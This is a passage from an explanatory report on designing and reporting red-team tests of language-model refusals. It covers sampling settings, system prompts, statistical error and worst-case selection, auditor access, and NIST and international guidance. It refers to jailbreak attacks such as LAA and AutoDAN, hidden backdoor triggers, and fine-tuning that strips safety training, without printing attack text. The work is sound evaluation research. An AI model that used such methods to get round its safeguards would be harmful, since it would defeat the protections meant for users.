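The main reply is that a developer can let auditors use a model's internals without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that run an auditor's analysis on the developer's own servers. Auditors could develop the analysis on a mock model they can fully access, then submit it to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues say designing such an interface is an open problem, because some innocuous-looking outputs can reveal parameters. For example, sharing a few weights may be harmless, but sharing the products of weights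 and activations may let someone reconstruct many more weights.

Secure hardware is another option for protecting a model during a remote evaluation. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, processes data in a part of the machine that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Tlaie and Farrell consider this the most promising approach, but they say nobody knows whether it can handle models with billions of parameters. They regard encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it as far from ready for modern language models.

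Auditors could instead work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site work in principle, but think it unworkable as a general rule for now, because AI has no equivalent agency and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. In the meantime, confidentiality agreements can help, as they already do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues note that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

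These replies are more convincing for AL2 than for AL3. Companies have already provided log-probabilities and fine-tuning through ordinary interfaces, and Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach. The case for white-box access to a leading closed model rests on tools that are unproven at that scale and on comparisons with other industries.

### What sampling control alone can establish

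A tester who has sampling control but nothing else from AL2 can draw only slightly stronger conclusions than a black-box tester, because they still can't use techniques that require probabilities, gradients or activations. Casper and colleagues' table has no row for sampling control.

Grey-box access lets the tester extend a result from one configuration to several, but this takes more responses. Three hundred refusals at each of five temperatures, or 1,500 responses in all, put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the rate of non-refusals at each temperature. If the tester wants 95 per cent confidence that all five limits hold at once, each limit rises to about 1.5 per cent. Pooling the responses would give a limit of 0.2 per cent, but only for the average across the five temperatures, and the rate at one temperature could be five times as high.

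Raising the temperature can also expose a weak refusal with fewer samples. Suppose a model complies with a request 14 times in 300 at a temperature of 2. Under the two-token formula, refusal leads by

$$d = 2\,\ln\frac{286}{14} \approx 6$$

which implies compliance about once in 400 attempts at a temperature of 1. A direct test at 1 would need more than 1,000 responses to find even three such cases. The two-token formula fits real responses only roughly, so the estimate is better for choosing which requests to sample more heavily than for reporting a rate.

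Other weaknesses stay hidden at any temperature. If a backdoor responds to a phrase that none of the test requests contains, sampling the responses differently is very unlikely to reveal it. Changing the temperature also doesn't show how easily someone could remove the safeguards by training the model further. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A model could refuse every request at every setting and still be vulnerable to this, which is a serious gap in the test if its weights are public or its developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

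## Choosing which settings to vary

Four temperatures, three values of top-p, three system prompts and five levels of reasoning effort make 180 configurations. Testing each configuration once on 200 requests would produce 36,000 responses, and the test would still not vary the length limit, quantisation or serving software. Testers therefore have to choose which settings to vary based on what they want to know.

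### Five rules and the questions they answer

Many safety benchmarks fix the temperature at 0 to make results easier to reproduce. The main objection is that this can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose, in the two-token formula, that refusal leads compliance by 0.5 points on all 100 requests to model A. For model B, refusal leads by 6 points on 90 requests, and compliance leads by 6 points on the other 10. At a temperature of 0, A never complies and B complies with 10 per cent of requests, so A looks safer. At a temperature of 1, A complies with 38 per cent and B still with about 10. Outside testers also can't fix the temperature at 0 on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because neither lets them choose it.

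Another rule is to use the developer's recommended default settings. Most users probably never change them, so the result describes the model as people usually use it. But defaults differ between models, so a gap in their results may come from the settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, partly addresses this problem. It recommends scoring every model's responses in the same way, but lets evaluators adapt prompts and settings to each model when measuring the best it can do. By the same reasoning, defaults are fair for comparing two products as sold, but not for finding out which company's training produced firmer refusals.

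A company about to release a chatbot should test the configuration it will deploy, including the system prompt and any filters, because only those results apply directly to the product. However, the results may stop applying as soon as someone edits the system prompt, and Park and colleagues showed how much an ordinary-looking prompt can matter. A model sold through an interface also has no single configuration to test, because every customer deploys it differently.

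The obvious rule for security is to report the worst case over all the settings an attacker can reach, since an attacker has no reason to use the safe ones. Official guidance broadly supports this. The Network suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes draft US guidance that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". But testers can report only the worst of the settings they tried, because there are endless possible system prompts, some of which are themselves jailbreaks. Picking the highest of many measurements also exaggerates the risk, as a later example shows.

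The last rule is to average over the settings that real users choose. If a share $w_s$ of requests arrives under configuration $s$, the average is

$$\text{expected rate} = \sum_s w_s \,\text{ASR}(s)$$

An average success rate, weighted by how often each configuration is used, predicts how many harmful responses a service will produce, provided that the test requests resemble the real ones. Usually only the provider has the usage data needed to calculate it. The average can also hide a rarely used configuration with a high success rate. If 95 per cent of requests use a configuration with a success rate of 1 per cent, and the rest use one with a rate of 20 per cent, the average is only 1.95 per cent, but the second configuration produces just over half of the harmful responses.

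| Rule | Question it answers | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | Which of two attacks or models gets more compliance under greedy decoding? | Narrow refusals look as safe as firm ones |
| Developer's default | How do two products compare as sold? | Settings differ along with the models |
| Deployed configuration | Is this product ready for release? | The product changes after the test |
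| Worst reachable setting | How much could a determined attacker get? | The highest of many measurements is partly luck |
| Average over users' settings | How many harmful responses will the service produce? | Rare but dangerous settings disappear |

A developer deciding on a release would do best to use two of these rules, reporting the rate for the deployed configuration and the worst rate among the settings that customers can reach. Someone who only wants to show that a failure is possible doesn't need any of these rules, because one real example is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of testing from their criticisms for this reason.

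### Which settings come first

Testers should first vary the settings that the attacker controls. A chat website exposes few settings, but an attacker with open weights can change all of them, so the tester has to rank them by their likely effect. System prompts rank above temperature for attackers who get one attempt, because changing the system prompt has moved the success rate on a single attempt by tens of percentage points, while changing the temperature has mostly moved it by a few. Temperature matters more when the attacker can keep trying, because a higher temperature can give more requests a small chance of success.

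The next settings to vary are those that differ between the test and the product. A laboratory may test a model at 16-bit precision and sell it at 4-bit, or cut test responses off at 150 tokens when customers can ask for thousands. Running the test on the version that customers will use removes these differences, and often takes less work than measuring their effects.

The remaining priority is any setting known to change how well a particular attack works. For example, Park and colleagues' conscientiousness prompt helped LAA but not AutoDAN against Llama 2 7B, so a tester who plans to use LAA should vary the system prompt even if earlier tests with AutoDAN suggested it was harmless.

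Park and colleagues call the choice of which system prompts to test an open question and warn against treating their five personalities as a standard set. A reasonable start is to test the deployed prompt, no prompt, and a few drawn at random from those customers have written. Drawing at random matters because the riskiest roles in that study weren't the ones a tester would have guessed.

Changing the random seed only produces another sample under the same settings, so the seed doesn't belong on the list of settings to vary. A tester should count runs with different seeds as repeated samples, and shouldn't search for the "worst" seed.

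### Changing one setting or several

The smallest plan starts from a base configuration and changes one setting at a time. With four temperatures and three system prompts, this takes six configurations: the base, three other temperatures and two other prompts. A crossed design tests all twelve combinations.

The extra six can reveal an interaction, in which the effect of one setting depends on the value of another. The interaction is large in the earlier example, where refusal leads by 4 points under one system prompt and by 1 point under the other.

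| | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt (d = 4) | 0% | 1.8% |
| Second prompt (d = 1) | 0% | 26.9% |

A tester who starts from the top left and changes one setting at a time finds that the second prompt has no effect and that the higher temperature adds 1.8 percentage points. The natural conclusion is that changing both would also add about 1.8 points, but the true rate is 26.9 per cent. The size of the interaction is the amount by which the two separate effects fail to add up:

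$$r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{prompt}} - r_{\text{temperature}} + r_{\text{base}} = 26.9 - 0 - 1.8 + 0 = 25.1$$

A second advantage of crossed designs is that every response helps to estimate the effects of both temperature and the prompt. When the settings don't interact, the tester can average over the prompts and compare temperatures with three times as much data.

The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Adding five levels of reasoning effort and two levels of precision to the example would require 120 configurations in a crossed design, compared with 11 when changing one setting at a time. A sensible compromise is to cross only the extreme values that an attacker can reach. Two values for each of four settings make 16 configurations, which will usually reveal a large interaction. This design can miss an effect that peaks in the middle of the range. Compliance, for example, probably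 peaks at moderately high temperatures, before the text becomes incoherent, so the highest temperature tested should be one at which the model still writes coherently.

### What 24,000 responses buy

A crossed design with 4 temperatures, 3 system prompts, 200 requests and 10 samples of each request under each configuration produces 4 × 3 × 200 × 10 = 24,000 responses. Labeling them all with a judge model doubles the number of model calls, and a person who spent a minute on each response would need 400 hours.

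Each configuration gets 2,000 responses, but these don't provide as much information as 2,000 different requests would. Ten responses to a request for a phishing email show how the model treats that request. They reveal almost nothing about a request for a fake prescription. According to Princeton University's comment, the NIST draft separates the same two sources of variation, the random sampling of responses and the choice of test items. For a test with $R$ requests and $m$ samples of each, the standard error of the one-shot rate is

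$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{R} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{R\,m}}$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the compliance probabilities across requests. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of a single response to request $i$. Taking more samples per request shrinks only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term, while adding requests shrinks both terms.

In the earlier case B, the model's probability of complying was 0.8 for a fifth of the requests and 0.05 for the rest, so $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.09 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.07.

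| Requests | Samples of each | Responses per configuration | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.9 |

Taking ten samples per request instead of three raises the number of responses from 600 to 2,000 but barely improves the estimate. Even unlimited samples of the same 200 requests would leave a standard error of 2.1 points. A tester who wrongly treated the 2,000 responses as independent would report a standard error of 0.9 points, making the result look about two and a half times as precise as it is.

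NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced a regression method that testers can use to separate these sources of variation in real data. NIST did this in tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, and also used the method to estimate the difficulty of each item.

If the planned test requires too many responses, the tester should first cut the repeated samples. Going from ten to three reduces the total from 24,000 responses to 7,200. The number of samples can also vary with the temperature, and Larsen recommends one sample under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. With one sample at 0, three at 0.3 and five each at 0.7 and 1, the test would take 8,400 responses. The tester should cut the middle temperatures next, keeping the deployed value and the highest an attacker can reach. With two temperatures and three samples at each,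 the total is 3,600. System prompts can have large effects, so the tester should cut them only if the test is still too large, and should cut the requests last.

Repeated samples of each request are needed to estimate an any-of-10 rate, which is hard to do from three samples, as explained earlier, and to detect small differences between settings. When both settings get the same requests, the variation between requests largely cancels out, and most of the remaining error comes from randomness in individual responses, which more samples reduce. In case B, if a setting had no effect on any request, the standard error of the measured difference would be 0.8 points with ten samples per request and 1.5 with three. A change of 3 points, the size that Chan and colleagues reported, would be clear with ten samples and borderline with three. Using more requests would work at least as well, but public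 collections contain a limited number.

### The danger of reporting the maximum

A search for the worst setting will find one even when all the settings are equally safe. Take 49 settings that all have a true success rate of 20 per cent, and measure each on 100 independent requests. The standard error of each measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. The highest of 49 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected maximum is 20 + 2.24 × 4, or about 29 per cent. A report that named this setting as the model's weak point would be describing luck.

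Testers usually send the same requests under every setting. Chance differences between settings then come only from how the model samples its responses, and the expected maximum in case B falls to about 26 per cent. But anything unusual about those requests affects every setting, so the results may all be too high or all too low.

The remedy is to choose the worst setting on one set of requests and measure it on another. In the example, the chosen setting would score about 29 per cent on the first 100 requests and, on average, 20 per cent on 100 new ones. Only the chosen setting needs the second test, so the total rises from 4,900 responses to 5,000.

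A second measurement corrects the exaggeration, but the first round may have picked the wrong setting. If one of the 49 settings had a rate of 30 per cent and the others 20, a first round of 100 requests per setting would pick it out only slightly more than half the time. Otherwise the tester would report a worst case of about 20 per cent, 10 points too low. With 400 requests per setting, the choice would nearly always be right. Testers could instead carry the five highest settings into the second round and publish all five results, which takes fewer requests.

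Park and colleagues ran LAA with the default state and five personality prompts on three collections of requests. Their data allow a rough check of how often the worst setting on one collection is also the worst on another. The table shows the state with the highest success rate, and that rate in per cent, for six of the seven models.

| Model | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
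| Llama 2 13B | Openness (38) | Openness (50) | Openness (14) |
| Llama 3 8B | Default (88) | Default (84) | Default (58) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Default (90) | Default (97) | Default (90) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Openness, agreeableness (96) | Openness, conscientiousness (95) | Default (88) |
| Mistral 7B | Openness (100) | Neuroticism (99) | Conscientiousness (89) |
| Vicuna 7B | Openness (98) | Default (95) | Agreeableness (86) |

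For three of the Llama models, the worst state was the same on all three collections. For three other models it changed, but their states differed by only 4 to 8 points on AdvBench, so which one came out worst there was probably due to chance in the choice of 50 requests. Success rates varied much more across collections than the ranking of states did. Openness was the worst state for Llama 2 13B on all three, yet its success rate ranged from 14 to 50 per cent, partly because Park and colleagues used a cruder keyword judge on the last two. No attacks on the seventh model, Llama 2 7B, succeeded on the last two collections, so it has no worst state there.

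A tester can avoid choosing by publishing the rate for every configuration. This works well for 12 configurations, but with 49, readers will look for the highest rate themselves, so the second measurement is still worth making.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice on sampling settings does not cover the tests for which those settings matter most. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidance from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Two weeks later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced practices that ten governments and regional bodies, including the US, the UK and the European Union, had preliminarily agreed on. The Network's fuller guidance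 builds on the CAISI draft and is mainly about capability, meaning how well a model performs a task. It excludes red-team tests, including automated tests of refusals.

Most of its advice carries over to security testing anyway. The Network asks evaluators to document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k. It also asks them to report the reasoning effort, the company serving the model, any known details of how it is served, and whether safeguards were on. A provider may serve a degraded model without announcing it, so evaluators should first check that results on a few items roughly match published ones.

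The Network calls tuning settings on the same data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. Citing a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final measurement. It describes these percentages as a rule of thumb, and they suit a search for the best prompt better than a measurement of risk. With 200 requests, about 50 would remain for the final test, and a measured rate of 20 per cent would then have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points. A security tester would usually do better to keep at least half of the requests for the final measurement.

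It also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write down and approve their plans before they start on the model. If the sampling settings were not preregistered, a developer could measure the success rate under all five rules, publish the lowest figure, and give a respectable reason for having chosen that rule.

In their comment to NIST, Princeton University researchers ask it to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement of an evaluation. They also want reports to include the variation between runs of each task and the worst outcomes alongside the average. Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark tests on 14 models, with each task repeated five times. The tests covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, but Larsen's results support the same practices in tests of refusals.

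Stating a sampling policy takes little space. Liquid AI's *Evaluation Methodology* explains in two sentences that the company's current evaluations use a temperature of 0.6 and no fixed seed, so that each attempt is a separate sample.

European rules give developers another reason to publish such details. The Network notes that an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning that results under test conditions should hold in real use. People need to know the settings to judge whether an evaluation meets either requirement.

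### What a report should state

A security test that depends on sampling settings should report:

- the question the test was meant to answer, the rule for choosing settings, and whether the testers fixed that rule before they saw any results;
- the exact version of the model, the date, the provider and, if known, the quantisation and serving software;
- the temperature, top-p and top-k, and whether the testers set these values, accepted the defaults or had no choice;
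- the full system prompt, any earlier conversation, the reasoning effort, the length limit and the state of any filters;
- which of these settings a user, a developer or someone with the weights could change;
- the source and number of the requests, the number of samples of each, and whether the result is a one-shot or an any-of-K rate;
- the judge, its own settings, and its error rates against human labels, separately for each model, attack and setting compared;
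- every configuration the testers tried, including those they discarded, with a margin of error that allows for repeated samples of the same request;
- for a worst-case figure, which requests the testers used to choose the setting and which they used to measure it;
- the label of every individual response, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that mismatched success rates are often impossible to correct afterwards without such detailed records.
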